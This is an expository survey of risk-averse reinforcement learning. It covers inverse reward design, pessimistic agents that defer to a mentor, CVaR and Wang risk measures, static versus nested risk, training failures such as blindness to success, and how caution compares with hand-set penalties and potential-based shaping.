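*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and does not think of lava. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore consider both rewards possible.

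In their model, the designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w* be the true reward and w̃ the written one, each a list of weights on features of the terrain. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the robot's path when it follows w̃ in training]),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a range of possible true rewards. The weights on dirt and grass affected its behaviour in training, so the written reward says a lot about them. The weight on lava did not, and it could still be almost anything. The robot then draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst one.

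In the hardest version of the test, the robot has no lava detector. It receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer fits a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target, but the test maps also contain 5% lava. A robot that followed the fitted reward often drove through the lava, because the reward gave those squares arbitrary values. A robot that planned for the worst case touched lava in fewer runs. The benefit was smaller when the designer had built the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

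In early tests, choosing the worst reward separately at each step worked much better than choosing one for the whole path. When the choice is made at each step, a single sampled reward only has to give a low value to one kind of terrain, not all of them. The digit policies were also more cautious when the worst case could differ from image to image.

The robot also avoids new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar terrain. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the robot observes, and inferring the weights requires solving a planning problem many times.

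In later work, agents infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) gave their agents five short demonstrations in each of 100 small grids. They compared policies that maximise the average over the possible rewards with policies that maximise the average of the worst tenth. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

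| How the agent estimates the rewards | Return under the true reward: average / cautious policy | Return in the worst tenth of possible rewards: average / cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling method, used as the reference | 75.4 / 75.8 | 59.9 / 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' faster method | 70.8 / 66.9 | 49.0 / 49.7 |
| An older fast method | −22.2 / 36.7 | −86.3 / 14.0 |

Planning cautiously made little difference to the worst tenth for the two better estimation methods. The choice of method mattered much more. The older method is overconfident, because its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Planning cautiously helped the older method a great deal but did not make up for its poor estimates.

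The policy that is best under the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst tenth of possible rewards. It goes straight through states the demonstrations never covered, because when the true reward is known there is no uncertainty to avoid. An agent that avoids those states gives up some return because it can't tell the good ones from the bad.

### A guarantee about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove the strongest result about dangers that nobody has described. It applies to an idealised agent that plans for the worst case across its most probable world-models, and it depends on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a practical system. The agent's list of models must include the true world, with a prior probability above zero, and a similar list of policies must include the mentor's. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and those the agent actually receives must never fall below some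 small positive number.

At each step, the agent calculates the best worst-case value it can achieve by itself. It also randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's own worst-case value is zero.

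In *posterior sampling*, an agent draws a model at random from its beliefs. Agents often use this to explore, because they sometimes draw an optimistic model, act on it and find out whether it was right. Exploring this way would make an agent bold in unfamiliar states, but Cohen and Hutter use posterior sampling only to decide when to ask.

Suppose an event E, such as a fire in the warehouse, has not happened yet. The agent's list of models includes one that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. (The list is certain to include this model only if checking for E takes little enough computation.) Until E happens, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. As long as the agent still considers this model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice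 to the mentor.

The copy drops out only if the agent's belief in it becomes too small. Belief in the true world can fall for a while through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. It follows that

P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β)/w_E,

where β is the share of its belief that the agent's chosen models cover and w_E is the prior probability of the copy. If w_E is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50,000, which says nothing about a probability. To bring the bound down to 1%, β has to be 0.99999999.

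In the long run, a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks approaches zero. If the mentor would never cause a certain disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the same guarantee applies to good events, so the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to cause something wonderful.

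### Which risk measures still work

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to adapt an algorithm like DSAC by applying its risk measure to the agent's ignorance instead of to chance. In the paper, the probabilities that govern the world are unknown. A policy has an average return under each possible set of probabilities, and the agent applies a risk measure to the spread of those averages. Because each average smooths out chance within an episode, the risk measure reflects only the agent's ignorance.

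*Dynamic programming* calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. A critic's learning target approximates this calculation. The paper is about which risk measures give correct values when the agent applies them one step at a time. It covers measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never give a lower score to an option that is always at least as good.

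If the unknown probabilities stay fixed, as they would for a real yard or aircraft, the worst case and the best case are the only such measures that work. If the probabilities are redrawn at every step, the mean works too. CVaR and the entropic measure fail in both settings, as does the Wang distortion for any nonzero ξ.

Part of the proof shows that a suitable measure must scale with the reward and add up over independent risks. The entropic measure doesn't scale with the reward, which is why its β depends on the units of reward. CVaR does, but it doesn't add up over independent risks. Suppose two independent gambles each lose 20 points one time in ten and otherwise win 10. With α = 0.1, each has a CVaR of −20, so the pair would have to score −40 if CVaR were additive. But both gambles lose together only one time in a hundred, so the worst tenth of their combined outcomes averages −13.

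The one-step calculation gets even the mean wrong when the probabilities are fixed. Suppose a machine gives 1 point per step and keeps running after each step with a fixed but unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, its true average value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The one-step calculation gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.39, or about 1.35. This is too low because a machine that is still running after one step probably has a high X, and the calculation leaves out that evidence.

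The result does not rule out caution about what the agent doesn't know at levels between the mean and the worst case, but the agent needs more than a value for each state. Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding information about the past to the state, using nested risk measures (which are harder to interpret), or improving the policy directly with gradient methods. Löhr and colleagues' car takes the first approach by planning over both its position and the number of steps it has taken, which lets it track how many points it has lost.

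## What does caution cost in return?

A risk-averse agent can earn less than a risk-neutral one for several reasons. It may deliberately give up some average return to make bad outcomes less bad, which is the only one of these losses that comes from caution itself. Its algorithm may optimize a slightly different objective from the one the designer intended. It may learn slowly because it ignores most of its experience, or it may avoid uncertain situations in training and never find out what it could have earned there. These causes need different remedies, but the final score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

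### The price of the preference

In the yard with two routes, the detour returns 5 points and the short route averages 7, so a robot that takes the detour gives up 2 points a trip on average. A better algorithm can't recover them, because the risk-neutral optimum is by definition the policy with the highest average return, and the best policy by any other standard can at most match it.

This argument assumes that both agents have the same reward, environment and available policies, and that each finds its exact optimum. Trained agents rarely find it, so a cautious agent can sometimes get a higher return in practice.

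The price also has an upper limit. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that CVaR rises with α, from the worst possible return at α = 0 to the mean at α = 1. A policy's average is therefore never below its own CVaR. The CVaR-optimal policy also has a CVaR at least as high as the risk-neutral policy's, so

average of the cautious policy ≥ CVaR_α of the cautious policy ≥ CVaR_α of the risk-neutral policy.

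The average return lost to caution can't exceed the gap between the risk-neutral policy's average return and its own CVaR. In the yard with α = 0.5, the short route averages 7 and has a CVaR of 4, so the loss is at most 3. With α = 0.1, its CVaR is −20 and the limit rises to 27, but the robot loses only 2 because the yard happens to have a detour that averages 5. Lowering α makes the agent willing to give up more average return, but how much it gives up depends on the alternatives available.

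That willingness can become absurd. Suppose one action returns 1,000 points with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise, while another always returns 1 point. An agent with α = 0.001 chooses the guaranteed point.

The windy-ledge agents of Clements and colleagues lost return almost entirely because of their risk aversion, since they found the best route for their objective. The risk-averse aircraft also finished its near-stall flight with a lower return, but nobody has computed the best policy for that aircraft, so we can't say how much of the loss came from its risk aversion.

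### Risk over the episode and risk at each step

*Static* risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. A designer who wants to judge a robot by the worst fifth of its trips would use this kind. *Nested* risk applies the measure at every step, to values it has already reduced for later risk.

Lim and Malik (2022) use two-step problems in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* to show that the two can favour different policies. In a version set in the yard, with numbers that satisfy their conditions, a delivery is worth 1 point. The robot can try the front gate, which is open 70% of the time, and if it is locked, try the back gate, which is also open 70% of the time. Or it can leave the parcel at a depot for a guaranteed 0.05 points. The robot uses CVaR with α = 0.2.

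Suppose first that the robot must choose between the gates and the depot before it sets out. Trying the gates fails only if both are locked, which happens on 9% of trips. The worst 20% of trips therefore comprises the 9% that fail and another 11% that succeed. This gives a static CVaR of 0.11/0.2 = 0.55, so the robot should try the gates.

The nested calculation starts at the back gate, which is locked 30% of the time. The worst fifth of outcomes there are all failures, so its value is 0. The front gate is also locked 30% of the time, so the worst fifth of outcomes there all lead to the back gate, and its value is also 0. A robot with a nested objective therefore goes to the depot and earns 0.05 points a trip, when it could have averaged 0.91 by trying the gates.

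DSAC is essentially a *greedy* agent, meaning that in every state it picks the action whose remaining return has the best risk score. In this problem, a greedy agent learns that the gates fail 9% of the time, scores them at 0.55 and tries them. Trying them is the best static policy but not the best nested one.

If the depot is next to the front gate instead, the robot can decide whether to go there after finding the gate locked. The best static plan is still to go on to the back gate. But a greedy agent at the locked gate considers only what lies ahead. The worst fifth of outcomes at the back gate is worth 0, against 0.05 for the depot, so the agent goes to the depot. Measured from the start, its return is now 0.05 on 30% of trips and 1 on the rest. Its static CVaR, the measure it was supposed to improve, therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.05, and its average return falls from 0.91 to 0.715.

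The greedy agent changes its plan at the locked gate for the same reason the robot did after the coin flip. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the trade-off between static and nested risk. The best policy for static risk may depend on what has happened so far, while the best policy for nested risk depends only on the current state. However, nesting compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step.

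Nested risk can also be too optimistic, according to Lim and Malik. Suppose a robot earns nothing on half of its trips. On the other half, it earns 30 points nine times in ten and loses 10 points otherwise. With α = 0.5, the nested value of the gamble is 22, so the trips that earn nothing count as the worse half and the overall nested value is 0. The static CVaR is −1, because the worst half of all trips includes those that lose 10 points. These losses don't affect the overall nested value because they happen in a situation that is good on the whole.

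### Small risks that partly cancel

The mismatch can matter even when nothing dramatic happens. Lim and Malik also use a task with three consecutive decisions. At each one, the agent chooses between a bold action, whose reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steady action, whose reward has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The rewards are independent and normally distributed, and γ is 0.9.

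With ξ = −0.5, the setting that Seres and colleagues list, the Wang score is the mean minus half a standard deviation:

| What the agent compares | Bold | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| The last decision alone | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 |
| All three decisions | 2.71 − 0.79 = 1.92 | 2.17 − 0.31 = 1.85 |

The bold action is better over the whole episode because independent risks partly cancel. Three decisions multiply the mean by 2.71 but the standard deviation by only 1.57. A greedy agent at the last decision ignores the rewards it has already collected, so it chooses the steady action. Given that later choice, it also chooses the steady action at the second decision and then at the first. Its average is 2.17 instead of 2.71, a loss of 20%, and it scores lower on its own risk measure. CVaR with α = 0.7 gives almost the same numbers.

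We shouldn't expect the same 20% for an aircraft controller, because it makes 3,000 decisions in 30 seconds and its risks are not independent. But the example shows that a greedy agent can be more cautious than its risk setting implies.

The same problem may explain a result on the Atari game *Asterix*. Lim and Malik trained agents to maximise the average of the worst quarter of their returns. The greedy agents did worse than risk-neutral ones on both the worst quarter and the overall average. Each kind of agent had only three training runs, and longer training might have changed the ranking.

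### Keeping a running balance

Lim and Malik's remedy is to give the agent a threshold that starts at the α-quantile of its predicted return. After each reward, the threshold falls by the amount received, adjusted for discounting. The agent then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the yard, the threshold starts at 1 point because fewer than a fifth of trips fail. At the locked gate, the expected shortfall is 0.3 for the back gate and 0.95 for the depot, so the robot goes on to the back gate.

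The corrected agents beat the greedy ones in the three-decision task, in *Asterix*, and in a simulated task of deciding when to exercise stock options. But *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that the method is for tasks in which some CVaR-optimal policy depends only on the current state. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that the method has no proof of convergence and works only for CVaR.

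In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott introduced a more general approach that makes the running balance part of the state. For a fixed threshold, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below that threshold, and ordinary reinforcement learning can minimise an average. The designer then searches for the best threshold. But the agent receives no feedback until the episode ends and the shortfall is known, so in a task with no fixed end it never receives any.

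Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread that feedback over the episode. Let b be the balance, which starts at minus the threshold and becomes (b + r)/γ after a reward r. The agent learns from a new reward,

r̃ = min(0, b + r) − min(0, b).

In their example, the balance starts at 0, γ is 0.5, and the rewards are +1, −3 and +1. The first gain gives a new reward of 0, because the agent has no deficit to reduce. It raises the balance to 1, which becomes 2 when divided by γ to convert it into the next step's units. The loss of 3 then gives a new reward of −1, because the balance covers the other 2. The deficit of 1 becomes 2 after the same conversion, so the final gain of 1 counts in full. With discounting, the new rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is how far the original return falls below zero.

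The new rewards always add up to the single payment at the end, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting balance, so they favour the same policies as that payment would. The formula has the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but it comes from the risk measure and requires no knowledge of the task.

Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge from any bounded starting estimate. They also prove that rounding the balance to a grid with spacing Δ causes an error of at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). This guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more cautious, because α gets smaller. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the bound is 9,900 times the grid spacing.

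The method was tested on a small map where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater. One training run produces policies for every value of α. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and between α = 0.6 and α = 0.5 it switched to a longer route. For small α, its CVaR was higher than a risk-neutral policy's. The comparison does not include a greedy distributional agent, so it doesn't show how much return the correct objective recovers. The method also stores a separate value for each of about 5,000 balances in every cell, and nobody has yet shown that it works with a neural network on a task as large as the aircraft one.

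### Blindness to success

An algorithm with the right objective can still fail to learn. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common way to train for CVaR. The agent plays a batch of N episodes, discards all but the worst fraction α, and adjusts its policy using

(1/αN) Σ (R_i − q_α) ∇ log π(actions in episode i),

where the sum runs over the episodes it kept, R_i is the return of episode i, q_α is the α-quantile of the batch, and the gradient ∇ is the change in the policy's weights that would make those actions more likely.

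With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, the agent learns from only the worst 20, while a risk-neutral agent would learn from all 400. Because the returns in those 20 episodes are all at or below the quantile, R_i − q_α is never positive. The agent therefore learns only by making the actions in bad episodes less likely, not by copying what worked in good ones.

If all the worst episodes have the same return, every term in the sum is zero and learning stops. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where a guard demands a payment in one episode out of five, averaging 32 points when it occurs. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR.

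During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so the agent had nothing to learn from.

Suppose a share β of episodes ties for the worst return, with β larger than α. The probability that the agent escapes within n updates is then at most

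n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05, 400 episodes per batch and a million updates, the chance of escape is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they are more likely to contain enough failures to fill the worst 5%. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help either, since that policy already takes the short path.

Their own algorithm makes two changes. First, the agent starts risk-neutral, and α falls gradually to its target over the first 80% of training, so that the agent can learn from early successes. (The conservative aircraft agents of Homola and colleagues instead started cautious and ended risk-neutral.) Second, a separate program chooses harsher training conditions, such as a guard who appears more often, and the updates correct for this. The agent needed both changes to learn the long path. It learned the short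 path with only the gradual change in α, and it remained blind with only the harsher conditions. The method requires a simulator or another training environment whose conditions a person can control.

Poor training also hurt performance in a driving game, where a car follows an erratic leader that very occasionally brakes hard. With α at 0.01, the standard method learns from only 4 of every 400 episodes, and it performed worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR. The improved method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the risk-neutral car's rare collisions.

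In the other task, an agent decides how many servers to run when demand occasionally jumps. A risk-neutral agent kept 4 running by default, and the standard CVaR agent kept 8 running all the time. The improved agent kept 5 and added more at peaks, which gave it both a better CVaR and a better average than the standard agent. Someone who compared only the first two agents might have concluded that safety required twice as many servers.

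Distributional agents waste less of their experience because the critic learns from every stored step. Greenberg and colleagues report that these agents still have similar problems, which is consistent with Ma and colleagues' walking robot failing to learn with CVaR. A Wang objective should be less vulnerable to these problems because an improvement anywhere in the distribution raises the score.

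### Avoiding what it needs to learn

Blindness to success means that an agent ignores the good experiences it has. A cautious agent may also miss good experiences entirely, because it avoids the actions that would lead to them.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of seeking uncertainty instead of avoiding it. The method trains a simulated robot arm without a written reward, so the agent learns what to aim for from comparisons between pairs of its own movements. It also trains ensembles of networks to predict the reward, the results of its actions and the long-run value, and uses the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. While it is still collecting comparisons, the agent plans movements with both high predicted return and high uncertainty.

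Averaged over training on ten tasks, this optimistic agent succeeded 76.1% of the time, while a version that gave no weight to uncertainty succeeded 62.6% of the time. The gap was largest on some of the hardest tasks. On one called Sweep Into, the optimistic agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other version 1.1%.

This comparison is between an optimistic agent and a neutral one, so it does not directly measure how much pessimism lowers success. An agent that actively avoided uncertainty would probably explore even less than the neutral one. Differences in where the agents explored explain only part of the gap, because the neutral agent also stopped favouring uncertain pairs of movements when it chose which ones to compare. That change alone lowered success to 69.3%.

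The team then tested caution after training by reversing the sign of the uncertainty bonus, which made the planner avoid movements for which the networks predicted different results. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | Standard evaluation | Penalty for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Button | 86.2 (3.7) | 51.0 (22.3) |
| Faucet Open | 89.5 (7.9) | 85.9 (20.0) |
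| Sweep Into | 36.4 (12.3) | 6.4 (0.0) |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 (4.9) | 30.8 (23.7) |

Success fell on all four tasks, but the standard errors are large, so the size of each drop is very uncertain. The standard evaluation seems to have used the trained policy network, while the cautious one used the planner, so the penalty may not be the only difference between them.

Nabail and colleagues suspect that uncertainty in their system is a useful guide to exploration but not a reliable sign of danger. This seems plausible because the arm has to touch a drawer handle to open it, and contact is hard to predict, so a penalty for unpredictability discourages the movement the task requires. The experiment recorded successes but not accidents, so it shows how much caution reduced success but not whether it prevented accidents. The arm also became risk-averse only after training, like the simulated boat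 that then crashed far more often, so neither result is much evidence about agents that practise caution from the start.

### When a cautious agent earns more

Some risk-averse agents earn a higher average return than their risk-neutral rivals. This does not contradict the argument that a risk-averse optimum can never have the higher average, because the agents in these experiments were not at their optimum. Call the gap between the average return of an agent's exact optimum and the average it actually achieves its *training shortfall*. Then

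gain from caution = shortfall of the risk-neutral agent − price of the preference − shortfall of the cautious agent.

In the yard, the short route averages 7 points and the detour averages 5, so caution lowers the average return by 2. But suppose that 30% of risk-neutral training runs fail and return 0, while the rest learn the short route. The risk-neutral robots then average 4.9, slightly less than the 5 that the cautious robots average if they all learn the detour.

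Caution can also increase return if the simulator is wrong, because the best policy in the simulator may not be the best one outside it. Patel and Ruszczyński's underwater robot improved its average outcome in exactly these cases.

The best evidence for a gain comes from *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). The team used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. It records accidents but leaves them out of the reward, so the team subtracted a fixed number of points for each one. They trained two kinds of robot on three tasks, with five runs each.

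Their agent ranks the 30 episodes in each batch by return and gives the worse ones more weight. They use a Wang distortion with a parameter of 0.5, which corresponds to ξ = −0.5 in the convention of Seres and colleagues. An episode at rank p, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, has a weight proportional to

e^(−0.5 Φ⁻¹(p)).

An episode at the 5th percentile gets about five times as much weight as one at the 95th. CVaR at α = 0.05 would have given nearly all the good episodes zero weight.

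In five of the six combinations of robot and task, the cautious agents had fewer accidents and a higher total reward than agents trained with two standard risk-neutral algorithms, PPO and TRPO. In the sixth, agents with a milder setting of 0.25 did the same. Total reward includes the points lost for accidents, so having fewer accidents raises it. But in another set of trials, the algorithms adjusted the penalty during training until accidents reached a fixed level, half that of an agent that ignored them. At that level, the cautious agents still earned more from the tasks themselves in all six combinations.

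Some of this advantage may come from other parts of the algorithm. Its rule for limiting the size of each update differs from PPO's, and the team found that their version worked better. But when they compared cautious, neutral and optimistic weightings within their own algorithm, the cautious ones earned the most reward and had the fewest accidents.

One explanation they offer is that the cautious agents explored more. Caution can also narrow exploration, as it did for the robot arm, whose planner avoided uncertain actions. The Safety Gym agents instead gave extra weight to episodes that had gone badly. Most actions that a policy samples are close to its usual choice. If such an action turns out worse than expected, the update makes it less likely and spreads the policy's actions more widely. Extra weight on bad episodes makes this happen more often, so the agent keeps trying alternatives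 for longer and is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy.

Markowitz and colleagues think exploration is only part of the explanation, because one of the rival algorithms varied its actions even more and earned a lower return. They also credit training that always focuses on what the agent currently does worst. Once the agent has learned to handle one kind of failure, its lowest-ranked episodes are failures of another kind, and it works on those next. A risk-neutral agent with unlimited training would eventually fix the same failures wherever doing so raised its average return. The cautious agents in Safety Gym may simply have fixed them sooner.

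## How does it compare with hand-designed rewards?

The cautious agents in Safety Gym learned from a reward that deducted points for every accident, so their training combined risk aversion with a hand-set penalty. Risk aversion and penalties work differently when used separately, and one well-known kind of reward shaping can't make an agent's best policy more cautious.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

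Designers often add points for progress so that an agent learns faster. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so the agent does best by never arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

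Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such mistakes. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, a step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses them again (with γ = 1), so riding in circles gains nothing.

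Their theorem is that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The potentials in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The final state has a potential of zero, which leaves −Φ(s_0). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of shaping reward has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task.

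The cancellation happens in every episode, not just on average, so the whole return distribution shifts by −Φ(s_0). Each of the four risk measures shifts by the same amount. Therefore, potential-based shaping doesn't change a risk-averse agent's preferences either.

This means potential-based shaping can't make the best policy safer. If the best policy runs along the ledge, it still does after shaping is added. The robot may fall less often while it learns, because it learns faster, but it ends up with the same policy. A designer who wants a safer best policy has to change the task.

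Suppose the designer gives every square on the ledge a potential of −25. The robot loses 25 points when it steps onto the ledge and gets them back when it steps off at the far end. If it falls, it also gets the 25 points back, because the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. If the designer forgets to return the points after a fall, the robot will take the detour, but only because the mistake amounts to a 25-point penalty for falling.

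*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several methods that convert arbitrary shaping rewards into a form that preserves the best policy. One of them, PIES, shrinks the shaping rewards during training. If a designer used it with a fall penalty, the penalty would protect the robot early in training and then fade, leaving the robot with an incentive to return to the ledge.

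### The penalty that matches risk aversion

In the yard where the short route returns +10 or −20 and the detour always returns 5, an extra fall penalty of k points lowers the short route's average from 7 to 7 − 0.1k. A risk-neutral robot takes the detour once k exceeds 20. If the robot falls with probability p, the short route averages 10 − p(30 + k), and the penalty has to exceed

5/p − 30.

The settings at which a risk-averse robot switches also depend on p. For the robot to switch, α has to be below 6p with CVaR, and ξ has to be below Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.97 with the Wang distortion. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, not a potential.

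| Probability of a fall | Extra penalty must exceed | CVaR: α must be below | Wang: ξ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| 5% | 70 | 0.3 | −0.68 |
| 1% | 470 | 0.06 | −1.36 |
| 0.1% | 4,970 | 0.006 | −2.12 |

A designer who wants to be sure that the robot avoids this ledge therefore needs a rough idea of how dangerous it is, whichever method they choose. Once they have set ξ to −0.5, for example, the robot takes the detour if it has learned that p is above about 7%. But a risk-neutral robot with a fixed penalty of 40 switches at almost exactly the same point, because its critic's averages also reflect how often it falls. For CVaR, the match is exact as long as p is below α, because the CVaR score then equals the average return with an extra penalty of 30(1/α − 1) points for each fall, which is 20 points at α = 0.6.

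Unlike a fixed penalty, risk aversion adapts to the scale of the rewards and to how often the robot falls. The 30 in that formula is the gap between a success and a fall. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap grows to 300 and the same α still works, but a hand-set penalty would have to rise from 20 to 200. The Wang distortion also increases the weight on falls by a larger factor when they are rarer. At ξ = −0.5, it has the same effect as an extra penalty of 35 points if the robot falls one time in ten, 72 points if one time in a hundred, and 114 points if one time in a thousand.

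This makes a risk-averse objective harder to audit. With a penalty of 20, a fall is 50 points worse than a success, and a detour is 5 points worse. Anyone who reads the reward can see that the designer considers avoiding one fall worth ten detours, and can object if that seems wrong. With ξ = −0.5, avoiding one fall is worth 13 detours if the robot falls one time in ten and 20 if it falls one time in a hundred, so an inspector can't work out the trade-off from ξ alone.

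Risk aversion also penalizes harmless uncertainty. Suppose the robot can make a safe trip to serve a customer who tips at random, earning 4 or 8 points with equal probability. A risk-neutral robot with a fall penalty prefers this trip, which averages 6 points, to a guaranteed 5. A robot with ξ = −1 values the trip at only 4.6 points and turns it down.

Very rare accidents are a problem for hand-set penalties. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) notes that an accident with probability p and penalty r changes the average return by −pr, so the penalty has to grow in proportion to 1/p. The variance of the return grows with pr². The penalties in the table give both routes the same average return, but the standard deviation of the short route's return is 15 points if the robot falls one time in ten and 158 if it falls one time in a thousand. The agent then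 needs a great many trips to tell which route is better. The paper concludes that hard constraints should be kept outside the learning system. Risk-averse agents also learn slowly when accidents are very rare, because at α = 0.006 only the worst 0.6% of trips affect the score.

Designers often set penalties by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret and depends heavily on the size of the other rewards. Some designers instead make the penalty grow with the speed of the collision, which gives them some basis for its size. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), the researchers started with a penalty of 100 and kept doubling it until their agents became less safe. The formula for the yard implies that a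 larger penalty can only make the robot more cautious, but it assumes that the agent finds its best policy. The final penalty was so large that one very unsafe run could dominate the average result.

### Risk aversion as a worst case

Imagine an opponent who can change the odds after the robot has picked a route. The opponent may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely as it really is. It will make the worst outcomes as likely as it can, and the robot's average return against this opponent is exactly its CVaR:

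CVaR_α(Z) = min E_q[Z], over all distributions q with q(z) ≤ p(z)/α.

Here p(z) is the true probability of the return z, and q(z) is the probability the opponent assigns to it. At α = 0.6, the opponent can make the chance of a fall one in six, which is the chance the robot was already acting on.

The same duality holds for every *coherent* risk measure, each with its own set of permitted odds. A coherent measure satisfies four conditions:

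- An option that is never worse than another never scores lower.
- Adding a certain amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Two gambles together never score less than the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR is coherent, and so is the Wang distortion when it is risk-averse. The entropic measure fails the scaling condition but has a similar worst-case form, in which the opponent may choose any odds but moving away from the true ones adds a penalty to the score. At the entropic threshold of β = 0.037, the opponent raises the probability of a fall to about 25%. This lowers the short route's average to 2.4, and the penalty adds 2.6, so the score is 5.

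The mean minus λ standard deviations is not a worst-case average. It can give a score below 5 to a ticket that always yields at least 5 points, even though the ticket's average is at least 5 whatever the odds.

An agent with a coherent risk measure is therefore equivalent to a risk-neutral agent that trains against an opponent that makes bad outcomes more likely. Nobody has to list the bad outcomes, because the reward determines which ones are bad and their true odds come from experience. The duality also gives a guarantee. If no return is more than 1/α times as likely after training as it was during training, the robot's average return won't fall below the CVaR it had in training. But the opponent can't produce a fall that never happened in training, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero. This is why CVaR didn't help the robot on ice or the car trained without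 any crashes.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the duality to uncertainty about the environment rather than to chance outcomes. Given a probability distribution over possible environments, the agent averages over chance within each environment at every step, then applies a coherent risk measure to those averages. Queeney and Benosman prove that this agent prepares for the worst permitted reweighting of the possible environments. The method needs data from only one training environment and doesn't require training an opponent. However, the designer still has to choose the distribution over environments and specify what counts as harm, because the method uses a separate cost signal with a safety budget.

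### Letting the agent find the penalty

A designer may know which states are bad but not how large the penalty should be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the other rewards are. They consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and define a safe policy as one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. According to their theorem, the best policy is safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below

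min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}.

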